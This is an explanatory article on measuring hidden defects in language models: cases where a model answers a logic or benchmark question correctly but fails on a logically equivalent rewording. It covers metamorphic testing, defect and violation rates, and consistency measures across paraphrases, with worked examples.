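# Measuring hidden defects in language models: defect rates over logically equivalent test questions

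## Background: accuracy, equivalent questions and metamorphic tests

A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded. Suppose a tester gives a model this argument: "All birds can fly. Tweety is a bird. So Tweety can fly." The tester asks whether the conclusion follows, and the model correctly says yes. The tester then changes only the first statement, to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and asks again. Now the model says no. Both versions of the statement rule out the same thing, a bird that cannot fly, and nothing else, so anyone who accepts one argument has to accept the other.

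Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) invented the Tweety pair as an illustration in *LGMT*, a study of how consistently models reason about logic, but real models do fail in this way. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions and several restatements of each. In one question, the premises are that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The restatement changes the rule to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". In April 2026, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode off, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. Gu and Chen had a restatement of the rain-and-ground kind for 290 of these questions, and the model got both versions right in only 72.4% of those pairs. They also counted some looser rewordings as this kind, such as asking whether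 a person who claimed that cats are not mammals would be wrong, so the figure does not measure the Tweety failure alone. OpenAI's o4-mini did much better, scoring 98.6% on the same pairs.

Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy on a benchmark is the fraction of its questions that the model answers correctly. If a benchmark contains only the original Tweety question, the model scores one out of one, and readers can't tell from that score that it would have answered the rewritten question incorrectly.

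A *source question* is an original benchmark question, and an *equivalent variant* is a restatement of it that must have the same right answer. A model's *static accuracy*, the usual headline score, is the share of source questions it answers correctly. A model that gets 73 of 100 source questions right has a static accuracy of 73%, whether it would also get all the equivalent variants of those 73 right or get a third of them wrong. The hidden defect rate measures these errors on the variants.

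Zhou and colleagues suspect that when a model answers a question correctly but gets a restatement of it wrong, the correct answer often did not come from reasoning. The model may have guessed or followed a surface pattern in the wording, or the benchmark question may have been in its training data. With three possible answers, a model that guesses at random gets a source question right one time in three, but gets both the source question and its variant right only one time in nine.

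### Premises, conclusions and three labels

A question's *premises* are the statements to assume true, and its *conclusion* is the statement to judge given those premises. The premises *entail* the conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. The premises do not have to be true in the real world. "All birds can fly" is false because penguins cannot fly, but the Tweety argument is still valid. A model that rejects the argument because of penguins is judging whether the premises are true instead of whether they entail the conclusion. Even then, it would have to reject both versions to be consistent.

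Much of the work on logical consistency uses three labels. Write $\Gamma$ for the premises, $q$ for the conclusion, $\neg q$ for its denial and $\models$ for "entail". The right label is

- True if $\Gamma \models q$,
- False if $\Gamma \models \neg q$,
- Unknown if the premises entail neither.

*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of logic problems written by students and researchers, includes an example with all three answers. In its premises, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey that does not belong to five of them. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True because that is the only type left. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False because the premises exclude it. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey. Unknown is a definite answer that can be checked like the other two, so a model that answers False about Joey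 is wrong.

The scheme fails if the premises contradict one another. No situation makes them all true, so they entail every conclusion and its negation, and the question has two correct labels. Zhou and colleagues used a solver to remove such questions from one of their source benchmarks.

### Restating a question without changing its answer

Two statements are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. If a tester swaps a premise for an equivalent one, the situations that satisfy the premises stay the same. The right label depends on those situations and on the conclusion, so it cannot move:

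$$\Gamma \equiv \Gamma' \quad\text{implies}\quad (\Gamma \models q \iff \Gamma' \models q).$$

The same holds with $\neg q$ in place of $q$, which covers the answer False, and the answer is Unknown in all remaining cases. A tester can therefore know that the source question and the variant have the same right answer without knowing what it is.

The Tweety rewrite uses *contraposition*, the law that "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P". The rewriter swaps the two halves and denies both. Doing only one of these steps gives a different claim. Swapping alone turns "all birds can fly" into "anything that can fly is a bird", and denying alone turns it into "anything that is not a bird cannot fly". Bats are a counterexample to both.

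*De Morgan's laws* describe how "not" applies to a whole "and" or a whole "or". Denying that a shop sells both tea and coffee means that it lacks tea or coffee, or both, while denying that it sells tea or coffee means that it sells neither. It is easy to misread "not both" as "neither". The models Gu and Chen tested had almost no trouble with these laws. GPT-5.4-mini got all 50 of their De Morgan pairs right, and the lowest score was 96%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

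Logically equivalent questions have the same answer, but they can differ in difficulty. From "all birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows in one step that Tweety can fly. If the first premise is replaced by its contrapositive, "anything that cannot fly is not a bird", the argument takes more steps: suppose Tweety could not fly; then Tweety would not be a bird; but Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly. A model might reason soundly about the original and still fail on the contraposed version, so a right answer that doesn't hold up under rewording was not necessarily a guess or a memory. This distinction may matter little to someone who relies on the model, since users do not choose their wording to suit it, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from the failures how the model reached its right answers.

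### Testing without a known right answer

The method of comparing answers to related questions comes from software engineering and is older than language models. Software testers face the *oracle problem*. To decide whether a program has passed a test, they need to know the right output, but often nobody knows it or finding it takes too much work. Logic questions, for example, are slow to label. Han and colleagues spent 980 hours writing, labelling and formally checking their 1,430 conclusions, or about 40 minutes each.

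Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, started from an observation about waste. Testers learn from the tests a program fails and put aside the ones it passes, though a program may pass a test and still contain a fault. They proposed building new tests out of the passed ones. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list:

4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40.

The program searches a sorted list by checking the middle entry and continuing in whichever half must contain the number. A bug makes it skip one entry whenever it moves to the upper half. When asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. Chen and colleagues then have the tester search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7 if 25 is at position 6. The program finds neither, which reveals the bug that the correct answer for 25 had hidden.

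A tester could check the answers for the list by eye, but that isn't practical in another of their examples, where a program reports the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way links. Confirming that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem. But the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so the tester can run the program in both directions. If the distances differ, the tester knows the program is faulty without needing to know the true distance.

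A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For a program $f$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, at least two of them,

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

The *input relation* $R_i$ defines how the inputs are related, and the *output relation* $R_o$ defines what must then be true of the outputs. In the Tweety case, $f$ is the model, $R_i$ holds when $x_2$ is $x_1$ with a premise contraposed, and $R_o$ is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. A *test group* consists of a source question and the one or more variants a tester compares it with. A *violation* occurs when the inputs satisfy $R_i$ but the outputs break $R_o$.

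If the model accepts one Tweety argument and rejects the other, the tester knows without any label that at least one answer is wrong. Identifying which one requires the benchmark's answer key. Agreement does not show that the answers are correct, because a model that rejects both Tweety arguments satisfies the relation but gets both wrong.

Metamorphic testing appeals to people who test language models mostly because it doesn't require labelled inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a tester can formulate a relation once and then apply it to millions of unlabelled inputs. Researchers were slow to apply the method to language software. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from January 1998 to June 2024 for papers that tested language software with explicitly stated metamorphic relations, excluding work concerned only with fairness or bias. They found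 44 papers, none from before 2018, and drew 191 different relations from them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing and language models. Publications in this area picked up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and grew fastest after 2024.

Cho and colleagues give an example of a violation. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a man with a musical instrument and asked whether it followed that he was performing. The model answered "neutral", this task's counterpart of Unknown. When they paraphrased the input, the model answered that it did follow. They note that the first answer was correct, since the man could have been playing at home.

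Metamorphic relations in this literature often require less than logical equivalence, because they need to preserve only what is relevant to the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies film comments as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" changes the meaning slightly but should not change the label.

### Answers that must stay and answers that must change

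All the language examples so far require the answer to stay the same, so a model could pass every such test by answering True to everything. To catch this, a tester needs to make edits that change the correct answer and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) included both sorts of test in CheckList, their method and software for testing language programs. An *invariance test* alters the input in a way that should not change the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a message to an airline whose tone the program has to judge. A *directional expectation test* alters the input in a way that should let the output move in only one direction. For example, if "You are lame." is added to the message, the program's rating must not become more positive. The team tested Google's commercial service for rating tone in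 November 2019, and it failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

A directional test does not always require the answer to change. If a message was already rated as negative as the scale allows, its rating can stay the same after the insult is added, and the program still passes. Other directional tests in CheckList specify the new answer. For example, a program should mark two questions as duplicates if both ask for the population of England, but not if one is edited to ask about Turkey. An edit like this, which changes the right answer to the source question, produces a *changed variant*. A model that repeats its old answer to a changed variant has failed to update, which is the opposite fault to a hidden defect.

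Gu and Chen turn "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground not wet?", which swaps yes and no. With three labels, there is also the case where the premises don't settle whether the ground is wet. They then don't settle the negated question either, so "Cannot be determined" (Unknown) remains correct. Negating the conclusion therefore yields a changed variant only when the source answer is True or False. A tester who expects a different answer every time will count correct Unknown answers as errors. The sound relation maps True to False, False to True, and Unknown to Unknown.

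### Settings and prompts

How a tester runs the model also affects whether two answers agree. *Temperature* controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next piece of text, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable piece. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0 wherever they could, so that a disagreement would reflect the change of wording rather than chance. This removes most of the chance, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the same prompt can still produce different outputs because of the hardware and software that run the model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may not accept a temperature setting at all. Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) report this for o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner in *LGMT*, which describes the testing software.

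*Few-shot prompting* puts a few solved examples before the question, while *zero-shot prompting* gives none. *Chain-of-thought prompting* has the model write out intermediate steps before answering. It can be used with either few-shot or zero-shot prompting, or left out, so one model can have four different violation rates on the same set of test groups.

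## Defining a defect rate for one question and one equivalent variant

In a test group of one source question and one equivalent variant, both questions have the same right answer. The model answers them separately, and the two answers together have five possible outcomes. In the table, a letter for each outcome stands for the number of test groups with that outcome. The examples come from the Tweety argument, where the right answer is True, and the counts come from an invented test of 100 groups.

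| Outcome | Letter | Example (source, variant) | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | $K$ (kept) | True, True | 62 |
| Right, then wrong | $L$ (lost) | True, False | 18 |
| Wrong, then right | $G$ (gained) | False, True | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | $D$ (different) | False, Unknown | 1 |
| Both wrong, same answer | $S$ (same) | False, False | 3 |

Two different wrong answers are possible only if the question allows at least three answers, so $D$ is always zero for yes-or-no questions.

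Every rate for a single variant is a fraction made from these counts. With $N$ for the total number of groups, the rates are:

| Rate | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | $(K+L)/N$ | 80% |
| Accuracy on the variants | $(K+G)/N$ | 78% |
| Consistent accuracy | $K/N$ | 62% |
| Violation rate | $(L+G+D)/N$ | 35% |
| Hidden defect rate | $L/N$ | 18% |
| Conditional hidden defect rate | $L/(K+L)$ | 22.5% |
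| Consistent-error rate | $S/N$ | 3% |

When the question was reworded, the model lost 18 of the 80 answers it had right, and 16 other answers went from wrong to right. Its two answers disagreed in more than a third of the groups, but its accuracy fell only from 80% to 78%. A tester who compares only the two accuracies may wrongly conclude that the rewording hardly mattered.

The 18 lost answers are *hidden* defects because the benchmark contains only the source questions and marks all 18 as correct. The hidden defect rate, which Zhou and colleagues named, is the number of hidden defects divided by all 100 groups, or 18%. The conditional rate divides the same number by the 80 groups where the model answered the source question correctly, which gives 22.5%.

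### Two identities

The first identity links the hidden defect rate to the two accuracies:

$$\frac{L}{N} = \frac{K+L}{N} - \frac{K}{N}.$$

The hidden defect rate equals static accuracy minus consistent accuracy. Every group with two right answers also has a right source answer, so subtracting those groups from all the groups with a right source answer leaves the groups where only the source answer is right. In the example, the hidden defect rate is 80% − 62% = 18%.

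The second identity holds because the five outcomes cover every case and never overlap. Their counts add up to $N$, so

$$\frac{K}{N} + \frac{L+G+D}{N} + \frac{S}{N} = 1.$$

Consistent accuracy, the violation rate and the consistent-error rate therefore always sum to 100%. In the example, they are 62%, 35% and 3%.

Readers can use the identities to check published figures. For GPT-5.2, asked to reason step by step without solved examples, Zhou and colleagues report a static accuracy of 73.34%, a consistent accuracy of 56.84% and a hidden defect rate of 16.50%, which satisfy the first identity. The consistent accuracy, the violation rate of 26.76% and the consistent-error rate of 16.40% add up to 100%, which satisfies the second.

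The identities also let a reader work out a rate that a paper omits, such as the consistent-error rate when the paper gives the violation rate and the consistent accuracy. But $G$ and $D$ appear only as a sum in these rates. In the example, subtracting the hidden defect rate from the violation rate leaves 17 groups in which the source answer was wrong and the variant answer was different. The reader also needs the accuracy on the variants to learn that 16 of those variant answers were right.

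The second identity shows why the violation rate can fall when a model makes more mistakes. Suppose the developer updates the model in the example, and in all 17 of those groups it now repeats its wrong source answer on the variant. The violation rate falls from 35% to 18%, but the consistent-error rate rises from 3% to 20% and accuracy on the variants drops from 78% to 62%.

### Which rates need the right answers

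Without an answer key, the tester can compute only the violation rate, by checking whether the two answers in each group match. In the example, they match in 65 groups and differ in 35, but the tester cannot tell that 62 of the matching pairs are right and 3 are wrong. Each differing pair contains at least one wrong answer, so the tester knows that at least 35 of the 200 answers are wrong; the true number is 42.

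All the other rates in the table require knowing the right answer. The variant has the same right answer as the source question, so a tester who starts from a labelled benchmark can compute every rate without labelling anything new.

Cho and colleagues compared the two kinds of check, using the benchmark's labels to mark the source answers but not the variant answers. That gives four outcomes instead of five, because $G$ and $D$ stay together. For the version of GPT-4 they tested, which dates from November 2023, the results were roughly:

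| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic relation satisfied | 64% | 21% |
| Metamorphic relation violated | 10% | 5% |

If every relation had required equal answers, these cells would be $K$, $S$, $L$ and $G+D$ as shares of $N$, but the match is only approximate because some of the 36 relations require the two answers to differ. GPT-4 got the source question wrong in 26% of all groups, and in only 5% of all groups was the source answer wrong and the relation also violated. A tester who had no labels and checked only the relation would therefore have missed about four-fifths of the wrong source answers. Marking only the source answers would have missed the 10% of groups in which the source answer was right but the relation was violated.

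### Why the violation rate includes corrected answers

A model violates the relation between equivalent questions by going from wrong to right just as much as by going from right to wrong.

Including the corrected answers is useful for finding faults, because each one shows that the model got the source question wrong, which a tester without labels would not otherwise know. It is less useful for measuring how far a benchmark score overstates a model's reliability, because the score already counts those source answers as wrong. In the worked example, 17 of the 35 violations are corrected answers. Treating the violation rate as the rate of failures that the benchmark missed would therefore give 35%, nearly double the true 18%.

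The hidden defect rate also depends on which wording is treated as the original. If the benchmark had used the variants as its original questions, the 16 gained answers in the example would count as lost. The hidden defect rate would then be 16%, and the conditional rate would be 16 out of 78, or 20.5%. The violation rate, consistent accuracy and consistent-error rate would stay the same, because their definitions don't distinguish between the original and the variant.

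Corrected answers also help explain why models fail on variants. If a model got its right answers by memorising the benchmark, it should lose some of them when the wording changes, but there is no obvious reason for it to gain new ones. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found both losses and gains across 13 models. They argue that memorisation alone cannot explain this, and that some apparent signs of memorisation may come from general sensitivity to wording.

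### How gains and losses cancel

The change in accuracy from the source questions to the variants is

$$\frac{K+G}{N} - \frac{K+L}{N} = \frac{G-L}{N}.$$

This is a *net* change, so it gives the difference between the gains and the losses but not the size of either. A model that loses 20 answers and gains 20 has the same net change, zero, as a model that loses none and gains none.

Faghih and colleagues found real cases close to the second kind. They wrote several paraphrases of each question and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They compared the grade of the original answer with the most common grade across the different wordings, rather than with the grade of a single variant, but the counting works the same way.

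One of their benchmarks was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 28.8% both on the original questions and by majority vote. Yet it lost 21.1% of its right answers (24 questions) and corrected 8.5% of its wrong ones (also 24). Another 20 answers moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", so the grade changed for 68 of the 396 questions, or 17.2%, with no change in accuracy.

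OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Its accuracy on 1,040 questions went from 38.3% to 38.4%, but it lost 45 of its right answers (11.3%) and corrected 46 of its wrong ones (7.2%).

These percentages are easy to misread. GPT-4.1 seems to have lost more than it gained, since 11.3% is larger than 7.2%, but it gained one more answer than it lost. The 11.3% is a share of 398 right answers, and the 7.2% is a share of 642 wrong ones. Let $A$ be static accuracy, $h$ the share of right answers lost (the conditional hidden defect rate) and $g$ the share of wrong answers corrected. Then

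$$\text{net change} = (1-A)\,g - A\,h.$$

A model with 90% accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one. For its accuracy to stay the same, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects would have to be nine times the fraction of right answers it loses.

Cancellation therefore matters less as models become more accurate. A model can gain only answers it first got wrong. If it scores 98% on the source questions, it can gain at most 2 points, so the hidden defect rate is at most 2 points larger than the drop in accuracy. A model that scores 50% could lose half of all the answers and gain the other half without changing its score.

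*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows one reason rewording can push answers both ways. The researchers studied multiple-choice tests in which the model writes nothing. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer option and takes the most probable one as its choice. The researchers reworded the options but not the questions. On a set of easy science questions, they replaced the right option with whichever paraphrase their smallest models rated most probable, and accuracy rose by about 8 points. When they paraphrased only the wrong options, accuracy fell by about 12 points.

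The first change went in the expected direction, because they picked the paraphrase that suited the model best. But the size of both changes shows that many answers depended on small differences in probability. Rewording an option so that it sounds more familiar can make the model switch to it, whether the option is right or wrong. If a tester rewords all the options, some wrong answers can become right and some right answers wrong in the same test.

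### Counting all cases or only the relevant ones

The choice between dividing by $N$ and dividing by $K+L$ is an instance of a more general choice, which Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, set out for rules of the form "if this, then that". They worked with models that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is Neutral. One of their rules involves three sentences. Their example, slightly reworded, is:

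- P: John is sitting in a train bound for Berlin.
- H: John is on his way to Berlin.
- Z: John is eating lunch in Berlin.

If P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. A model that makes the first two judgements but not the third breaks this rule, and the tester can detect this without knowing the right label for any pair.

Li and colleagues define two rates. An "example" here is a group of sentences to which the rules apply, such as a pair or a triple. *Global violation* is a share of all the examples:

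$$\rho = \frac{\text{examples in which the model breaks a rule}}{\text{all examples}}.$$

*Conditional violation* has the same numerator but a smaller denominator:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{examples in which the model breaks a rule}}{\text{examples in which the "if" part of a rule holds}}.$$

They introduced the second rate because a model obeys an "if–then" rule automatically whenever the "if" part is false. If a model never judges that P entails H, it can never break the rule about John, however poorly it reasons. The two rates are related by

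$$\rho = \tau \times \text{share of examples in which the "if" part holds},$$

so a model can lower its global violation in two ways. It can follow the rule more often when the rule applies, or it can make judgements that cause the rule to apply less often.

Ordinary error is a special case of both rates. Li and colleagues treat a labelled example as a rule whose "if" part is always true, so the model should give that label in every situation. The two rates then have the same denominator, and both equal the share of examples the model gets wrong.

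They tested BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than those behind current chatbots. A version trained for this task scored about 90% on a standard test. But it failed at a conditional rate of about 46%, meaning that in about 46% of the triples where it judged that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it did not judge that P contradicts Z.

The team then trained BERT further, adding a penalty for breaking the rules. One rule was that contradiction works in both directions: if the first sentence contradicts the second, the second contradicts the first. Li and colleagues published counts from one training run, with 100,000 pairs of sentences that the model judged in both orders. These counts give the following rates:

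| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in at least one order (the rule applies) | 26,803 | 5,327 |
| Contradiction in only one order (the model breaks the rule) | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| Global violation | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| Conditional violation | 60.0% | 24.4% |

Global violation fell to about a twelfth of its old value. This was mostly because the model found fewer contradictions, so the rule applied to only a fifth as many pairs. When the rule did apply, the model broke it about 40% as often as before, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the fall in global violation.

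Hardly any of the improvement for the rule about John was of this second kind. Global violation fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, while conditional violation fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. After the extra training, the model rarely made the two judgements that trigger the rule, but when it did, it still failed to draw the conclusion almost half the time.

This does not mean that the training made the model worse. The sentence pairs came from randomly chosen captions on the same topic, so most were probably unrelated, and Neutral was often the right label. Accuracy on the two labelled test sets also rose slightly, from 90.1% to 90.2% on one and from 83.5% to 84.2% on the other. But global violation alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that now makes fewer of the judgements that trigger it. Li and colleagues note that without labelled examples, their method can push every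 prediction towards Neutral. A model that always answers Neutral has a global violation of zero, and its conditional violation is undefined because the rules never apply.

Later researchers adopted the conditional rate. *BeliefBank* (2021), a system that stores a model's beliefs and checks them against one another, scores consistency as $1-\tau$, but it counts rules instead of examples. Suppose ten rules apply to one example and the model breaks one of them. Li and colleagues would count the whole example as a violation, giving a rate of 100%, while *BeliefBank* would count one violation in ten, giving a rate of 10%.

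Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, deal with a related problem, which is that some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. If A and B are each true or false at random, "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so it holds 75% of the time. They therefore rescale the probability $s$ that a model satisfies a rule, using the probability $s_0$ of satisfying it by chance:

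$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

Adjusting for chance lowers a raw score of 90% on "if A, then B" to 60%. For the stricter rule "A exactly when B", which holds by chance 50% of the time, the same 90% becomes 80%. Even after this adjustment, a model that never accepts A gets a perfect score on "if A, then B", because it satisfies the rule every time.

### What each denominator is good for

The hidden defect rate and its conditional form are Li and colleagues' global and conditional violation rates, applied to the rule that if the model answers the source question correctly, it also answers the variant correctly. The model answers the source question correctly in $K+L$ groups and breaks the rule in $L$ of them. Global violation is therefore $L/N$, and conditional violation is $L/(K+L)$.

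A model can therefore also lower its hidden defect rate by getting fewer source questions right. A model that gets every source question wrong has a hidden defect rate of zero. One that guesses at random among three labels has a rate of two in nine, or about 22%, not far above the 18% in the worked example. The conditional rates of these last two models are much further apart, at 67% for the guesser and 22.5% for the model in the example.

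The same thing happens with real models. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 answered 94 of 1,032 original questions correctly and lost 39 of those answers in the majority vote. GPT-4.1 answered 398 correctly and lost 45. GPT-3.5's losses were a slightly smaller share of all questions, 3.8% against 4.3%, but only because it had so few right answers to lose. It lost 41.5% of its right answers, while GPT-4.1 lost 11.3%.

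Dividing by all groups is useful for estimating how many failures to expect. If a company's questions resemble the benchmark's, a hidden defect rate of 18% means that the model would answer about 180 of every 1,000 questions correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in the variant. Rates with this denominator can also be added and subtracted, which is why the two identities work. The conditional rate measures how reliably a model that answers the original correctly also answers the variant correctly, and is better for comparing models with different accuracies.

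Even then, the two models' conditional rates are not fully comparable, because they cover different sets of questions. The 398 questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly probably include many harder ones that GPT-3.5 got wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the models only on source questions that both answered correctly.

The conditional rate also becomes unreliable when a model has few right answers. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered only 5 of 1,124 SimpleQA questions correctly and lost 2 of them. That gives a conditional rate of 40%, but one more or one fewer lost answer would have made it 60% or 20%. The even smaller Qwen3 0.6B, with its reasoning mode off, got none of its 1,106 questions right, so its conditional rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Faghih and colleagues list it as 0.0, the same figure a model would get for keeping every right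 answer.

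## Rates over several variants, and how much consistency a given accuracy allows

A source question can have many equivalent variants, and a model may get some of them right and others wrong. The five outcomes for a single pair of answers do not cover this, so testers use measures that cover the whole test group. For example, a test might have five source questions with four variants each, where the right answer is always True (T) but the model sometimes answers False (F) or Unknown (U).

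| Question | Source | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | 5 |
| 2 | T | T | T | F | T | 4 |
| 3 | T | F | F | F | U | 1 |
| 4 | F | T | T | T | F | 3 |
| 5 | F | F | F | F | F | 0 |

Faghih and colleagues define most of the measures in common use. For these 25 invented answers they come out as follows:

| Measure | Share of ... | Value |
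|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | source questions answered correctly | 60% |
| Average accuracy | all answers, in any wording, that are right | 52% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | questions whose most common answer is right | 60% |
| Any-correct rate | questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 80% |
| All-correct rate | questions answered correctly in every wording | 20% |
| Mismatch rate | questions whose source answer differs from the most common answer | 40% |
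| Conflict rate | questions that get at least two different answers | 60% |

The model's accuracy is 20% or 80%, depending on the measure. Accuracy stays at 60% under majority voting only because the model loses question 3 and gains question 4. The mismatch rate counts both questions but not question 2, where one variant fails and the majority is still right. The conflict rate counts all three. Neither rate counts question 5, which the model gets wrong in every wording.

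With several variants, a question has a hidden defect if the model answers the source correctly but gets at least one variant wrong. Questions 2 and 3 have hidden defects, so the hidden defect rate is 40%. This rate now equals static accuracy minus the all-correct rate. Accuracy can also be well above the all-correct rate on real benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% across wordings but answered only 58.5% of the questions correctly in every wording.

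### Measuring the degree of disagreement

The conflict rate treats one stray answer in five the same as an even split. Other metrics measure how much the answers in each test group disagree, then average over groups. The *mode share* is the fraction of wordings that get the most common answer, which averages 80% in the example. *Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two randomly picked wordings of the same question get different answers. It is 34% in the example if the two wordings must be different. Faghih and colleagues' formula allows the same wording to be picked twice, which lowers it to 27%.

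*Entropy* measures how evenly the answers are spread. If a fraction $P_l$ of the wordings gets answer $l$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_l P_l \log_2 P_l.$$

The entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly between two options. It averages 0.61 in the example. Faghih and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, here $\log_2 4 = 2$, and get 0.31. When there are only two or three possible answers, this adjustment can lower the score as paraphrases are added, even if the answers remain just as divided. An even split between True and False scores 0.5 with four paraphrases but 0.25 with sixteen.

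*RoParQ* (2025), which covers multiple-choice questions in three wordings, uses another scale. It takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averages this over all questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of the average. The score therefore rises by one point each time the average standard deviation halves. A model that gets every wording of every question wrong has a standard deviation of zero, so its score is infinite.

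The choice of measure can make the same models look quite stable or only moderately so. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), a study of how models judge moral dilemmas, compared answers to five paraphrases of each prompt. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, and pairs of answers agreed 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

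### Why more variants find more failures

Suppose each variant independently breaks 5% of a model's right answers. The chance that at least one of $n$ variants breaks a given answer is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 5% for one variant, 22.6% for five and 64.2% for twenty. Now suppose instead that every variant breaks the same 5% of answers. The rate then stays at 5% however many variants the tester adds. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. In the middle column below, half of the right answers never break and the other half break 10% of the time on each variant.

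| Variants | Independent failures | Half the answers fragile | Always the same failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 43.9% | 5% |

All three models fail equally often on any single variant, so a study with one variant per question could not distinguish them. But they call for different responses. For the model in the right-hand column, a developer can look for what the fragile 5% have in common, whereas the model in the left-hand column will get almost any question wrong, even one it first answered correctly, if users reword it enough times.

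Published failure rates are therefore hard to compare unless the number of variants is the same. One paper might report that 5% of right answers become wrong on at least one variant and another that 22.6% do, even though both tested the same model, because the second used five variants instead of one. Average accuracy does not have this problem, because adding wordings of similar difficulty does not systematically raise or lower it.

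Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original wording and five paraphrases of each question. The share of questions given the same answer in all wordings fell as each paraphrase was added, ending at around 70% to 85% on average. This share can only fall or stay level, because once a model has given two different answers to a question, no further wording can make its answers consistent. The researchers take the steady fall as a sign that paraphrasing increasingly confuses the models and that the paraphrases are sound, but neither conclusion follows from the direction of the change. They also added the paraphrases in reverse order, a more informative check, and got nearly the same curve, which suggests that no single paraphrase was responsible for the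 fall.

Lunardi and colleagues also found that among the smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, and they could not fully explain why. Part of the reason may be that some weak models always picked the same option number. Four of the weakest models have identical rounded scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each of them did this. The researchers kept the options in the same order for every paraphrase, so such a model would have a conflict rate of zero.

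### Comparing test groups of different sizes

Test groups often differ in size even within one study, because some paraphrases fail a quality check. Faghih and colleagues tried three filters on their grade-school maths questions, which left an average of 8.44, 4.37 or 7.30 paraphrases per question. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of turning a right answer wrong, the share of groups of those sizes with at least one failure would be about 35%, 20% and 31%. A stricter filter would therefore seem to make the model more reliable only because fewer paraphrases remained, and the model would look less reliable on questions that are easy to paraphrase than on others.

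A remedy comes from research on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks, introduced a measure of how often an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. The same formula works for wordings. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ wordings right, then the chance that $k$ different wordings, drawn at random from those $n$, are all right is

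$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The tester computes this for each question and then averages. For the five questions above, the average falls from 52% at $k=1$ to 38%, 30%, 24% and 20% at $k=2$ through $k=5$. The $k=1$ value is average accuracy, and the $k=5$ value is the all-correct rate. A study with five wordings per question can also report its result at $k=3$, so readers can compare it with a study that had only three.

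To measure hidden defects, the tester keeps only the questions whose source version the model answered correctly, and draws only from their variants. In the example, the conditional hidden defect rate is 41.7% with one variant, 50% with two and 66.7% with all four.

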